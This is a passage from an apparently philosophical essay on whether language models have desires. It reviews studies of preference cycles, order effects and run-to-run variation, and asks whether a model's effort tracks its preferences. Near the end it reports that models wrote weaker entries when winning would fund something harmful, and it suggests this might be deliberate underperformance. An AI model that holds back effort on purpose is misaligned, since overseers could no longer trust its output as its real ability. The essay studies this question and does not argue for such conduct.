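Wasson and colleagues ran stricter tests on five models with reasoning switched off. Each prompt described two wrongs, such as a boy throwing rocks at cows and a student copying a classmate's exam answers, and asked which was morally worse. The wrongs illustrated seven moral principles, including physical care, fairness and loyalty, which makes 21 pairs. They showed each pair at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. They calculated each choice probability from the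 model's probabilities for "1" and "2" as the first token of its answer, so there was no sampling error.

| Sets that fit, out of 12 | One ordering, 1/2 threshold | One ordering, 9/10 threshold | Mixture of orderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Of the 60 sets, 36 (60%) fit one ordering at the 1/2 threshold, 8 (13%) did so at 9/10, and 13 (22%) fit a mixture. The 60% is far above the roughly 0.24% expected if a coin flip decided the more frequent choice in each of the 21 pairs. But the models seldom followed their orderings firmly. DeepSeek's choices fit one ordering at the 1/2 threshold in nine of its 12 sets, but in none at 9/10.

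The 36 sets give some support to the view that a model wants what it chooses most often, because in each set the most frequent choices form a consistent ranking. They give less support to the view that choice probabilities show how strongly the model prefers one option to another. At the 1/2 threshold, an option may barely beat both the one just below it and the one at the bottom, so the probability of choosing it over another option need not grow with the distance between them in the ranking.

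The low figure for mixtures is harder to interpret, because the mixture test leaves almost no margin for error. In two sets, GPT-5.2 followed one ranking at the 9/10 level in every pair and still failed the test. Probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.92 would fail, for example, because 0.99 + 0.99 − 0.92 = 1.06, which is above the limit of 1. It would be odd to call a model incoherent for departing from a ranking this rarely.

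The test can also be too easy to pass. In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) applied it to 20 open models that chose between gambles. The models passed in an average of 25.2 of 30 conditions at a temperature of 0.2, and 28.1 at a temperature of 2. Song and colleagues attribute the rise to the higher temperature pushing every probability towards 0.5. A model that chooses at random with equal probability from every pair always passes, because 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 is well below 1.

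A model that picks each option half the time in every pairing of A, B and C could be following the ordering ABC in half its runs and CBA in the other half. It could also be splitting its runs evenly between ACB and BCA, or have no preferences at all. The pairwise probabilities are the same in all three cases, so anyone who holds that the model's desire is the distribution over orderings would need other evidence to find out which distribution it is.

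### The order of the options, and what averaging hides

Each of the five models faced every severity level twice, with the pairs in opposite orders. In 26 of the 30 cases, reversing the order gave a different ranking or a different set of violations. In eight cases, it changed whether a ranking existed. At the fourth severity level, Grok treated harm to physical well-being as the worst wrong in one order and as the second least bad in the other. These changes are harder to excuse than changes between severity levels, where the wrongs themselves differed, because reversing the order changes nothing that matters morally.

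When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, the instability disappeared. The averages for four of the five models fit both a single ordering, at the 1/2 threshold, and a mixture of orderings. All four models ranked physical care first and loyalty last, much as most people do. Gemini's average fit a mixture, although none of its 12 sets did.

Wasson and colleagues call this an aggregation artifact, which the mathematics makes likely. Averaging sets of choices can create a fit to the mixture model but can't destroy one, because an average of mixtures of orderings is itself a mixture of orderings. But averaging can both create and destroy a single ordering at the 1/2 threshold. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 for choosing A over B, B over C and A over C fit the ranking ABC, and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 fit BCA, but their averages of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45 form a cycle.

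They also write that the averaged rankings of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok match none of those models' individual sets. This is true of DeepSeek and Grok, but according to the detailed results, GPT-5.2 gave exactly its averaged ranking at the fourth severity level, in both orders. Its average therefore describes part of its behaviour.

Order effects matter for both the modal and the distributional view of desire. Suppose a model picks the poem over the Python bug in 95% of runs when the poem comes first in the prompt, and in 15% when it comes second. An experimenter who averages the two gets 55% and may report a slight preference for the poem, though neither order produces a slight preference. On the modal view, the model wants the poem more in one order and the bug more in the other. On the distributional view, it has two strong and opposite desires, one for each order. It would be more natural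 to say that the model mostly favours whatever comes first, and that the 55% is what remains after the two order effects cancel.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Chawla and colleagues conclude that several orderings explain models' choices better than one. Wasson and colleagues find little evidence that models draw on several orderings, and say that when choices are consistent, one ordering usually describes them. Part of the disagreement is over what "random utility model" means. Chawla and colleagues use it for a set of fixed scores with independent errors from a single distribution. Wasson and colleagues let the scores vary together in any way, which makes the model equivalent to a mixture of orderings. Only the narrower definition implies strong stochastic transitivity, so the voting paradox fits only the wider one.

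The two studies also define "one ordering" differently. Wasson and colleagues count 36 sets as following one ordering because they passed the 1/2 threshold, whatever their pattern of errors. Chawla and colleagues reject a much more specific claim, that choices follow one ordering with independent errors. The two studies agree in rejecting that claim, since 47 of Wasson and colleagues' 60 sets failed the mixture test, and any set that fails it is also inconsistent with one ordering with independent errors.

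The remaining difference is in how well a mixture of orderings does, which the studies measured in different ways. Chawla and colleagues tested whether a mixture predicts missing choices better than one ordering does, which it can do without fitting the choices exactly. Wasson and colleagues tested for an exact fit. A mixture could reduce prediction error in every one of Wasson and colleagues' sets and still fail to fit 47 of them exactly.

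Differences in the data could also contribute. Chawla and colleagues sampled choices repeatedly and combined the results from all wordings and orders before fitting the mixture. Their formula has no term for wording or order, so some components may reflect how they presented the pairs. The two studies also used different models, and Wasson and colleagues took their probabilities before the model had written anything.

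### Cycles that follow a rule

Some choices may come from neither one noisy ranking nor several. Chawla and colleagues mention that a chooser who compares options on more than one feature can produce cycles. In one such rule, from Tversky's 1969 experiments with gambles, the chooser takes the larger prize if the chances of winning are similar, and the better chance otherwise. A person who follows this rule may prefer each gamble to the next in a series that starts with a 7/24 chance of $5.00 and an 8/24 chance of $4.75 and ends with an 11/24 chance of $4.00. But she will prefer the last gamble to the first, because their chances differ noticeably.

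Song and colleagues gave their models gambles like these. They found 330 cycles among three gambles, 222 in the direction that Tversky's rule predicts and 108 in the opposite direction. One model, Qwen 3 30B, produced 54 of the 222, so it contributed a lot to the overall lean towards the human pattern.

If a model always followed such a rule, it would break the triangle condition as badly as possible, with probabilities of 1, 1 and 0. But its choices would be perfectly predictable, and an action-based theorist could say that the model wants both a large prize and a good chance of winning, and trades one off against the other in an unusual way. On both the modal and the distributional view, there would be a clear answer for each pair of gambles, but the answers could not be combined to show which gamble the model wants most.

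### Choices made after reasoning

Most of these results concern answers given without reasoning, so they may not carry over to a model that writes a long chain of reasoning before it picks a task. The main exception is the study by Chawla and colleagues, who recorded reasoning models' answers after the chain. DeepSeek-R1 14B and gpt-oss-20b both failed the test for a single ordering on all four tasks, so reasoning does not guarantee one. But the study did not compare the same model with and without reasoning, so it cannot show whether reasoning adds or removes orderings, and Wasson and colleagues leave that question open.

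Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, studied choices closer to the example of the three tasks. They had 20 models, nine of which always reason, choose between two questions or two pieces of work and then start on the one they chose. When the options were questions, more capable models were less likely to choose in cycles (correlation −0.67). When the researchers excluded models with a strong bias towards one position, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. They fitted one ordering to each model and did not compare it with a mixture of orderings. The fall in cycles could mean that more capable models have fewer orderings, or that they make fewer errors in following one.

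Reasoning may not remove the effect of presentation order either, since it strengthened position bias in Buchanan and Foster's small test. In Qwen 3 8B, one of the four models they tested, reasoning also switched the bias from one position to the other.

To test this directly, an experimenter could take one model whose reasoning she can switch on and off, and offer it the three tasks in pairs. She should run each pair about 1,000 times and analyse each wording and order separately. Even then, chance would move the triangle sum by about 0.026 in the voting-paradox case. The true sum in that case is exactly 1, so about half of such experiments would give a sum above 1 even though the choices come from a mixture. She should therefore reject a mixture only if the sum is at least 1.05.

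Even if the choices clearly fail the triangle condition, individual runs may still follow rankings. The condition assumes that the mixture of rankings is the same for every pair, but the options may influence what a chain discusses. Most chains might discuss what the user needs when the options are the poem and the Python bug, but discuss which task is easier when the options are the two bugs. Each run could then reach a complete and consistent ranking of all three tasks, even though no fixed mixture of rankings would fit all the choices.

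## The view that each run has its own desire

If each run can follow its own ranking, desires may belong to individual runs. On this run-level view, a model prefers neither the poem nor the bugs before it starts reasoning. It comes to want one of the tasks as it reasons, and this can be a different task in each run.

The view relies on how the early part of a chain of thought influences the rest. If a chain opens with the pleasure of writing, further remarks about writing become more likely. Halfway through such a chain, the run may be firmly disposed towards the poem. For example, if the poem's file were locked, the model would open another one. The model has no such steady disposition across all its runs, because 60% of them end with it choosing one of the bugs.

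On this view, the 40 runs that want to write a poem in the example with three tasks do not conflict with the 60 that want to fix code, just as library visitors do not conflict when they borrow different books. The poem's 40% share also no longer measures how strongly anything wants to write it, because a single run could want the poem wholeheartedly even if such runs were rare.

The view would be empty if it meant only that each run wants whatever it ends up choosing. No run could then choose something by mistake, even if it deleted a user's files. A defender of the view therefore needs evidence of the desire from elsewhere in the run, such as the model's response to the locked file.

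### Threads and conversations

If each run has its own desire, something in each run must have that desire. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to "quasi-agents" tied to the memory thread of one conversation, rather than to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. A system has a quasi-desire if we can interpret its behaviour as showing that desire. Chalmers admits that this standard is easy to meet. In a passage quoted in Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), Chalmers notes that we can interpret even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map as desiring to cross the apartment.

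Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, give Chalmers's reasons for rejecting the abstract model. It is a mathematical function that need not run anywhere, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it. He also rejects the hardware, because a conversation can move from a server in New York to one in Texas, and one chip can process many conversations at once. Chalmers therefore chooses the thread, a series of running copies of a model in which each is the successor of the one before. A copy is the successor of another if its context is the conversation up to that point.

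Chalmers was writing about conversations with users, but his definition also gives a clear answer for an experimenter who sends one prompt 100 times. No run receives another run's text, so no run is the successor of another, and she has started 100 threads. The answer would be less clear if a user asked for a second version of the eleventh reply in a conversation. The two versions would belong to threads that share ten exchanges and then split, and a desire that formed in the third exchange could carry over into both.

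But the 100 threads could all want the same thing, just as two people can both want lunch. The threads start out identical, so any difference in what they want must come from their chains of thought.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein takes a similar position in a comment on pauldfr's Substack newsletter. He worries that much talk of models playing roles comes from a misguided attempt to find one set of beliefs and desires for a whole model. He would instead assign beliefs and desires to individual agents, "roughly individuated by the conversation". Goldstein was not discussing repeated runs either, and his wording leaves open whether 100 replies to one prompt count as 100 conversations.

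Goldstein's work with Harvey Lederman suggests a way to decide. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Goldstein and Lederman look for entities whose behaviour we can predict from a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely. They propose that each instance of a chatbot tends to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also pursues any goals that the prompt specifies. Since all 100 runs have the same training and prompt, they would all have the same desires under this proposal. Runs that end in different tasks would then differ in their beliefs or in how they broke a tie. Even if each run is a separate agent, Goldstein and Lederman's approach supports attributing different desires to those agents only if doing so improves our predictions enough to justify the finer division.

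Beckmann and Butlin also consider personas, which are stable characters with their own values, such as the helpful assistant that developers train a chatbot to be. On their model-persona view, the mechanisms in a model that produce one persona are a single mind, however many conversations they take part in. If the model answers as the usual assistant in all 100 runs, those runs are 100 branches of one mind. They argue that contradictory beliefs across branches are no stranger than a person believing different things at different times. The same could hold for desires, so one mind could want to write in 40 branches and to fix code in 60. Each desire would still arise in a particular run, but the runs would not be separate agents.

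### Replaying a choice

Running a model repeatedly from the same state resembles a thought experiment about free will that the philosopher Peter van Inwagen published in 2000. Alice is deciding whether to lie, and nothing in the past determines what she will do. God repeatedly returns the universe to the moment before her choice and lets it run again. In the passage that Peped's *Van Inwagen’s Libertarianism* quotes, lies and truths are nearly even after about 100 replays and remain so after about 1,000. Van Inwagen expects anyone watching to become convinced that the outcome of the next replay is a matter of chance. The original choice was just like the replays, so it seems to have been a matter of chance too.

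Buchak breaks this "rollback argument" into steps in *Free Acts and Chance*. If Alice's choice is undetermined, the share of replays in which she lies will almost certainly settle at some number, say 30%. The best explanation is that she had a 30% probability of lying each time, including the first. And if an act has a definite probability beforehand, it is no freer than the toss of a biased coin.

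Buchak objects that we have no reason to expect the share of lies to settle. Van Inwagen relies on the law of large numbers, which applies only to events that already have a fixed probability, but he was trying to establish that Alice's choice has one. Alice might lie in the first replay, tell the truth in the next 9, lie in the next 90, tell the truth in the next 900, and so on. The share would keep swinging between about 1/11 and 10/11.

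This reply may work for Alice but not for a language model, because each of the model's choices has a definite probability before the run begins. Pruss (2022) lists three possible results of the replays: the share of replays ending in a given choice settles between 0 and 1, every replay ends in the same choice, or the share never settles. For a model with fixed weights, prompt and settings, the law of large numbers practically rules out the third.

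Another reply, from Laura Ekstrom, is that the argument confuses two meanings of "chance". As Shabo explains in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, an event can be a matter of chance because its probability was below 1, or because it happened without intention or purpose. Alice's lie had a probability below 1, but she may still have told it for a reason. Ekstrom thinks van Inwagen has not shown that a purposeful act is unfree if it was not certain to happen.

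Shabo answers that the argument works without the word "chance". He imagines Clara, who must decide whether to accept a bet. Scientists have hidden a device in her head that scrambles her deliberation and gives her an even chance of accepting. Half the time the device fails and she decides for herself, but by coincidence her chance of accepting is still even. If we replay only the occasions when the device fails, she accepts in about half of them, and nothing before the decision distinguishes the replays where she accepts from those where she doesn't. Shabo finds it hard to see how her decision is more up to her than which of two lights comes on in a randomising machine.

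A reasoning model has a built-in randomiser, but it acts on every token instead of once before the decision. By the time one run chooses the poem and another chooses the Rust bug, they have usually written different chains of thought. If a chain has raised the probability of the poem to nearly 1, the choice follows from what the model wrote. If the probability is still 0.40 at the end of every chain, the last random draw decides, and the model is in much the same position as Clara.

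### Wanting without control

Van Inwagen's argument concerns whether a choice is up to the person who makes it, and wanting something doesn't require that kind of control. Nobody decides to be thirsty, but a thirsty person still wants a drink. Shabo accepts that Clara acts when she takes the bet, and doubts only that what she decides is up to her. Clara may therefore want to accept the bet in the replays in which she accepts it. Similarly, a run may want to write a poem even if random draws led it to choose one.

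The replays limit what a desire at the start could explain. Alice is in the same state before each replay, so nothing about that state explains why she lied this time instead of telling the truth. Likewise, nothing a model wanted before its first token can explain why this run ended in the poem and the next in the Rust bug. An initial desire might explain why 40% of runs end in the poem, but not which ones. Proponents of the run-level view look for the explanation of each ending in the chain, where the runs differ.

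However, Alice may have wanted all along both to spare a friend's feelings and to be honest, and acted on one of these desires in each replay. The model could similarly have all three desires in every run, with the chain only determining which one it acts on. This is close to the distributional view, and counting outcomes can't distinguish it from the view that each chain creates a new desire.

The experimenter could look for a difference by offering a second choice within the same run. After the model picks the poem, she tells it that someone else has already written one, and offers it a choice between writing a short story and fixing a bug in a Go program. Suppose the model chooses the story in 40% of fresh runs. If its desires keep the same strength throughout, it should also choose the story in about 40% of the runs where it first picked the poem. If it chooses the story in 90% of them,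 those runs have acquired a disposition that fresh runs lack.

That disposition may just be a habit of repeating earlier choices. As a control, the experimenter could delete the reasoning from the transcript and leave only the choice of the poem. If the model still chose the story 90% of the time, the reasoning would not be needed to explain the result.

### What the chain adds

If the chain creates the desire, we still need to explain why the chain went that way. In the example, half the chains are mostly about the freedom to choose. The weights, prompt and settings explain why the share is one half, and the random draws explain which runs belong to that half. None of these is a desire to write a poem. A defender of the view can accept this, because desires often have causes that are not desires. For example, someone may come to want bread because she happened to walk past a bakery.

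But the walker was already disposed to want bread if she smelled it, and the smell only triggered that disposition. A critic could say the same of the model. Given the same half-written chain, its weights assign the same probabilities to each continuation, whichever run the chain came from. On this account, all 100 runs have the same dispositions and differ only in their circumstances, namely the text written so far.

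The disagreement is over whether the chain is part of the agent or part of its surroundings. A person's recent thoughts are part of her, so if she talks herself into writing a poem, we say she has changed. Beckmann and Butlin give some reason to treat a run the same way. As a model processes each token, it stores internal numbers that it reuses for later tokens. In one experiment they describe, Anthropic's model Claude had to write a line rhyming with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A signal for "rabbit" appeared before Claude wrote the line's first word, when the transcript did not yet show the plan, and it steered the line towards that ending.

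Beckmann and Butlin also tested whether these stored numbers affect later behaviour. They gave Qwen 3 32B, an open model, a conversation in which the assistant had come to describe itself as conscious. They then edited the stored numbers for the assistant's earlier replies without changing the text. When asked "who are you?", the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten attempts before the edit and a language model in all ten after it. So a model's internal record of a conversation can affect what it does even when the text stays the same. Beckmann and Butlin call these results preliminary, and the experiment tested how a model describes itself, not which tasks it chooses.

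The critic can reply that, without such an edit, the same model computes almost exactly the same numbers whenever it reads the same text. If an experimenter copies half of a chain of thought into a fresh run, she also copies the supposed desire. This sounds odd, but our ordinary ways of talking about desire are little help here, because nobody can copy a person halfway through a thought.

### When the desire begins and how long it lasts

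In the example, the probability of the poem rises from 0.4 to 0.7 in chains that are mostly about the freedom to choose. Whether such a run wants to write a poem depends on how strong a disposition has to be to count as a desire. If a single sentence raises the probability close to 1, it is natural to say that the desire began with that sentence. If the probability rises gradually, any starting point will be arbitrary, but this is not a serious objection because people can't name the exact second they became hungry either.

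Gradual changes complicate the claim that 40 runs want to write and 60 want to fix code. Of the 50 runs whose chains are mostly about the freedom to choose, 15 end in code. If a 0.7 probability of writing a poem is enough for a desire, these 15 runs wanted to write one before they switched, and the figures of 40 and 60 describe only what the runs wanted at the end.

There may also be no single desire until late in the run. Shanahan (2024), in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, suggests that if we think of a language model as a simulator, it generates a set of characters "in superposition". On this view, the first half of a chain of thought might fit both a character who will write the poem and one who will fix the bug, and only the rest of the chain would rule one out.

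A run that ends after a few thousand tokens could still be long enough to have a desire. Stalnaker's definition has no minimum duration, and people have desires that last only seconds, such as the desire to scratch an itch.

Congdon doubts that anything in a conversation lasts even that long. He points out that a developer could switch between two models at every token, and he expects the text would still be coherent. He concludes that if threads exist at all, they exist at the level of single tokens. On that account, nothing would last long enough to want a poem throughout a run.

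Beckmann and Butlin's work suggests a reply. Two different models can't use each other's stored numbers, so each would have to process the other's text from scratch. When one model writes the whole chain, its internal states are much more closely connected. At token 101, for example, Llama 3 70B draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions. So even if two alternating models can write a coherent text, that doesn't show that a run of one model lacks these connections. But the number of links shows only that a lot of information passes along the run, not that any of it amounts to a desire.

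A thread can also outlast a desire. Some chat programs delete the reasoning chain before the user's next message. Chalmers's thread would continue, because the rest of the conversation becomes the context for the next reply. But if the chain created a disposition to write and the visible answer doesn't mention it, the disposition might disappear with the chain.

### Preferences that people form while choosing

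People also form desires by deliberating. In experiments in the early 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets, a good chance of a modest prize and a small chance of a large one. Many chose the bet they were more likely to win but put a higher price on the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic came to think that people often construct a preference when asked for one, instead of consulting one they already have, and that how they are asked affects which preference they construct.

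Someone with no firm holiday plans may talk herself into a trip to the mountains over dinner. By the end of the evening she really wants to go, although a different remark might have led her to choose the sea. If a preference constructed in this way is still a preference, then a run's desire can be real even though the chain of thought created it.

The comparison is imperfect because Lichtenstein and Slovic changed the question, while all 100 runs answer the same one. O'Donoghue and colleagues' work on noise also suggests that some apparent reversals are compatible with a stable preference. Finally, the holidaymaker remembers her decision the next morning and books a train, whereas nothing of one run's desire carries over to the next.

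People construct their preferences from lasting attitudes. The holidaymaker likes quiet and dislikes crowds, which makes her more likely to settle on the mountains. The model's weights similarly make some chains of reasoning more likely than others. So even if a run's desire to write a poem is real, it remains an open question whether the model had any desire before the run began.

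## The view that there is no fact about what the model wants

There may be no correct answer to the question of what the model wanted before its runs began. On this view, once we know that the runs split 40, 35 and 25, and what each run would do if it met an obstacle, there is nothing more to discover. But the claim that there is "no fact" about what a model wants can mean different things, and evidence that it is true in one sense may not show that it is true in another.

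### Three kinds of indeterminacy and one denial

People who say there is no fact about what the model wants may mean that "wants" is vague. A man who is 178 centimetres tall is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and measuring him again won't settle the matter. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein attributes to the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel the view that a system has beliefs and desires if it fits our everyday stereotype of them. Someone who wants to write a poem typically chooses to write one, looks for another way if the first fails, and is disappointed if nothing works. A model might choose the poem in 40% of runs and open another file if the first is locked, but drop the poem at the slightest hint that the user would prefer code. It would fit part of the stereotype, so it would neither clearly want to write the poem nor clearly not want to. Vagueness affects only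 borderline cases like this one. A model that chose the poem in 99% of runs and worked around every obstacle would clearly want to write it.

A second possibility is that several accounts of the model's beliefs and desires fit its behaviour equally well, as the holism objection suggests. On one account, every run wants to help the user, but they have different beliefs about what is urgent. On another, the runs want different things. If both accounts predict every choice equally well, there may be no fact about which is right. This follows only if having a desire is just a matter of behaving in ways that the desire explains well, as interpretationists such as Donald Davidson believe. Someone who thinks desires are particular states inside the model can say that one account is true even if we can't tell which.

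The options may also be incomparable for the model. It may want to write the poem and want to fix the Python bug, without wanting one more than the other or wanting both equally. There would then be no fact about which task it wants more, even if each desire were definite.

Finally, some people who say there is no fact about what the model wants mean that it has no desires at all. This view is incompatible with indeterminacy because, if they are right, there is a fact about what the model wants, which is that, like a stone, it wants nothing.

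### The small-bonus test

Philosophers use a small bonus to distinguish incomparable options from equally good ones. Suppose Maya can't decide whether to become a nurse or a carpenter. If she valued the two jobs exactly equally, an extra $50 a year for nursing would lead her to choose nursing. If she still can't decide with the extra money, she didn't value the jobs equally, and since she prefers neither, they seem to be incomparable for her.

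Because a model's choices are noisy, its version of the test measures how often it picks each task. Suppose the model picks the poem in 50% of runs and the Python bug in the other 50%. The experimenter then makes the poem slightly more attractive, for example by adding that the user will print it in a newsletter. If the model is nearly indifferent, the poem's share should rise a little. In a logit model, an improvement worth 0.2 times the noise scale raises the share to 55%, 0.4 times raises it to 60%, and 0.8 times raises it to 69%. If the tasks are incomparable, the share should stay at 50% until the improvement is large.

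The experimenter should first check that the model treats the bonus as an improvement, by offering it the plain poem and the newsletter poem. Suppose it picks the newsletter poem in 90% of runs. If its choices come from one ordering with independent errors, the plain poem and the Python bug have equal scores, so it should also pick the newsletter poem over the bug in 90% of runs. A share that stayed near 50% would be strong evidence against such an ordering. A share of 65% would be weaker evidence, because two versions of the same poem are easy to compare and the model may make fewer errors with them.

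Small shifts take many runs to detect. An experimenter needs about 1,600 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a move from 50% to 55%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. With 100 runs, she would detect it only about 11% of the time, so finding no shift would be very weak evidence that there was none. Using a series of larger bonuses takes fewer runs, because a move to 70% can be detected with only about 90 per condition.

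A flat response doesn't prove that the options are incomparable. A model would also ignore a small bonus if it strongly preferred the poem in half its runs and code in the other half. To test for this, the experimenter could let the model choose, then offer to swap its task for the other one plus a small bonus. If the model has a strong preference in that run, it should refuse. If the options are incomparable, it has no particular reason to refuse or accept. A model that always picks the first task on the list would also ignore the bonus, and its choices would split evenly if the experimenter swapped the order in half the runs. She can rule this out by keeping the order fixed.

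### Answers of "equal" and "depends"

It would be much easier to let the model report that it has no preference. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tried this with 24 models in *Mind the Gap*. Each model compared pairs drawn from 16 abstract values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and could name a value or answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". The share of neutral answers ranged from 48.2% to 100% across the models. They also gave the models 3,000 moral dilemmas in which these values conflicted. Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 still mostly picked a side, while versions of Mistral 3 8B gave neutral answers almost every time.

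Mahajan and colleagues interpret neutral answers as a sign of indeterminate preferences that forced choices hide. But "equal" is a definite answer, and so is "depends" in many cases. Someone who wants coffee in the morning and tea in the afternoon would say "it depends" if asked which she prefers, even though her preferences are definite. Truthfulness and privacy are so abstract that "depends" may be the right answer.

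The neutral answers could also come from trained caution, since developers often train chatbots not to take sides on contested questions. The large differences between model families fit this explanation. However, another result suggests that neutral answers partly reflect how strong a preference is. When Llama 3.1 405B had to name a value in every pair, the resulting ranking had a rank correlation of only about 0.2 with its forced choices in the dilemmas. When Mahajan and colleagues allowed neutral answers and built the ranking only from the remaining comparisons, the correlation rose to about 0.7. If the neutral answers were unrelated to the model's preferences, leaving them out should not have raised the correlation.

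Mahajan and colleagues used deterministic decoding, so their results don't show whether the model's choices would vary between runs. An experimenter could take the pairs of values that the model answered neutrally, remove the neutral options and run each pair many times in both orders. If the model picked the same value in 95% of runs, its neutral answer probably reflected caution. If its choices split evenly and adding a small bonus to one option didn't change the split, incomparability would be a more likely explanation.

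### Working for a preferred outcome

A model might also rank outcomes consistently without wanting any of them. In a paired comparison, it only names the outcome it prefers, which does nothing to bring that outcome about. On an action-based theory of desire, effort is better evidence than a stated choice, because a model that wants to save 1,000 people and believes that writing a better essay would save them should be disposed to write one.

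Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models. They first had each model choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving people of different nationalities from a terminal illness or saving different species of animal. From these choices they estimated how highly the model ranked each outcome. The rankings were consistent, correctly predicting an average of 94.4% of the choices not used to estimate them.

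They then gave the models four kinds of writing task: essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other language models judged 8,400 pairs of entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

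The entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). Zhou and Ackerman found no reliable improvement for any model on any of the tasks, and a larger gap between the two outcomes made no difference. Letting the models reason before writing the essays didn't help either.

When the prompt urged the models to try hard, their entries won 76.8% of the time against entries written without that instruction. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" gave a win rate of 61.2%. So the judges could detect better writing, and the models were not already writing as well as they could.

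This is good evidence that the models had little or no desire for the outcomes they ranked highly, if they believed the prompt. A model that doubts its essay will save any pandas has no reason to try harder, however much it wants to save them. General disbelief is a less likely explanation, though, because when winning would fund something harmful, the models' entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries for a competition with no stated outcome. Zhou and Ackerman excluded outright refusals from this comparison.

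On an action-based theory, that drop could be a sign of desire, since writing a worse essay could keep a harmful project from getting funded. But the harmful text may have disrupted the writing in some other way. An experimenter could tell these explanations apart by telling the model that the harmful project gets the money if the model's essay loses. A model that wants to prevent the harm should then write better than usual.

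Zhou and Ackerman did not test the newest frontier models, and effort is only one kind of action. They describe an earlier study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Zhou and Ackerman don't conclude that models have no desires. Performance improved after an instruction to try hard, as we would expect from a model that wants to do what the user asks.

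The same method could test the choice between the poem and the bugs. The experimenter would ask the model to translate a text and promise that if it does well, it can write the poem next. In other runs, she would promise that it can work on one of the bugs instead. If the translations were equally good under both promises, it would be hard to argue that the model chooses the poem in 40% of runs because it wants to write one.

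### Whether a language model must choose in cycles

Goldstein argues that language models can't have coherent preferences because of how they produce text. A model that picks the most likely answer to "Which do you prefer?" is doing something different from an agent that works out which option best satisfies its desires. He concludes that the model's choices will form cycles.

Goldstein assumes that an ideally rational model would be semantically coherent, meaning that its answers to related questions reflect one consistent set of probabilities. For example, it should answer "yes" to "Is A true?" with the same probability as it answers "no" to "Is A not true?". He also assumes that the model is uncertain about which ordering of the options to report. In his example, it gives a probability of 0.4 to the ordering ABC, and 0.2 each to BCA, CAB and CBA. It then gives a probability of 0.6 to A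 over B, to B over C, and to C over A.

If the program always takes the most probable answer, the model picks A over B, B over C and C over A, as in the voting paradox. Someone could exploit this with a "money pump", charging the model a small fee for each swap until it has its original option back and less money.

Goldstein says that such models are guaranteed to have intransitive preferences. His example shows that a cycle is possible, but an equally uncertain model can have a consistent ranking. If the three probabilities of 0.2 went to ACB, BAC and BCA instead, the model would favour A over B, B over C and A over C. Goldstein recognises that much depends on whether the orderings largely agree.

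He is also not quite right that any two orderings are enough to make a money pump possible if the program samples its answers. If the two orderings are ABC and ACB, the model picks A over both other options every time, so its choices can't form a cycle.

How often cycles occur also matters. If a model answers the three questions in Goldstein's example in separate runs, its sampled answers form a cycle 28% of the time, barely more than the 25% we would get from coin flips. If it follows the ordering ABC with probability 0.95 on each question, its answers form a cycle about 5% of the time. Among real models, those that Zhou and Ackerman tested passed checks for transitivity, while other experiments have found many cycles.

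People also choose in cycles sometimes, so an occasional cycle can't rule out desire. Goldstein accepts this, and says we can explain much human inconsistency as an attempt to get what one wants, disturbed by noise or specific biases. He thinks language models are different because we already have a better explanation of their choices, namely that they follow their token probabilities.

But this explanation and one in terms of desire could both be true. Even if a complete account of someone's neurons predicted that she would order fish, she would still have ordered it because she wanted it. Token probabilities are also not clearly different from noise around a goal, since a model's one-token choices fit the logit rule exactly. Goldstein mentions this kind of rule in a footnote but does not explore it.

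Goldstein's argument also mainly concerns questions asked in separate conversations. Within one conversation, the model can read its earlier answers and keep later ones consistent with them. He therefore suggests that a conversation may contain a coherent agent even if the underlying model is not one. He leaves open whether such an agent would have coherent desires or would only be sticking to its earlier choices. If he is right about cycles, his argument counts against the model having one set of desires across all its runs, but it doesn't show that a single run wants nothing.

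### Whether sampling can be choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues more broadly that a language model can't be morally responsible for its outputs. According to Keshet, moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to an action and regard that action as its own. This in turn requires intrinsic intentionality, which means that the agent's thoughts are about things in a way that is meaningful to the agent itself. A thermometer's reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and Keshet thinks the same is true of a language model's outputs.

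Keshet says that when a model gives different answers to the same prompt, each answer is a random draw from a learned distribution and doesn't involve weighing alternatives. On this view, the same is true of reasoning models and of voting over several reasoning chains, because returning the most frequent answer is not the same as endorsing it.

Keshet is surely right that randomness alone doesn't make something a choice, but it doesn't rule out choice either. Keshet's conclusion would be the same if the program always took the most probable token and every run were identical. The argument therefore depends mainly on the claim that models lack intrinsic intentionality, and little on the variation between runs.

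The argument is also about responsibility, which, like free will, requires more than desire does. To conclude that a model has no desires, we would need the further premise that desires require intrinsic intentionality. Many philosophers would accept that premise, but it doesn't hold on a theory that defines desire purely by dispositions to act.

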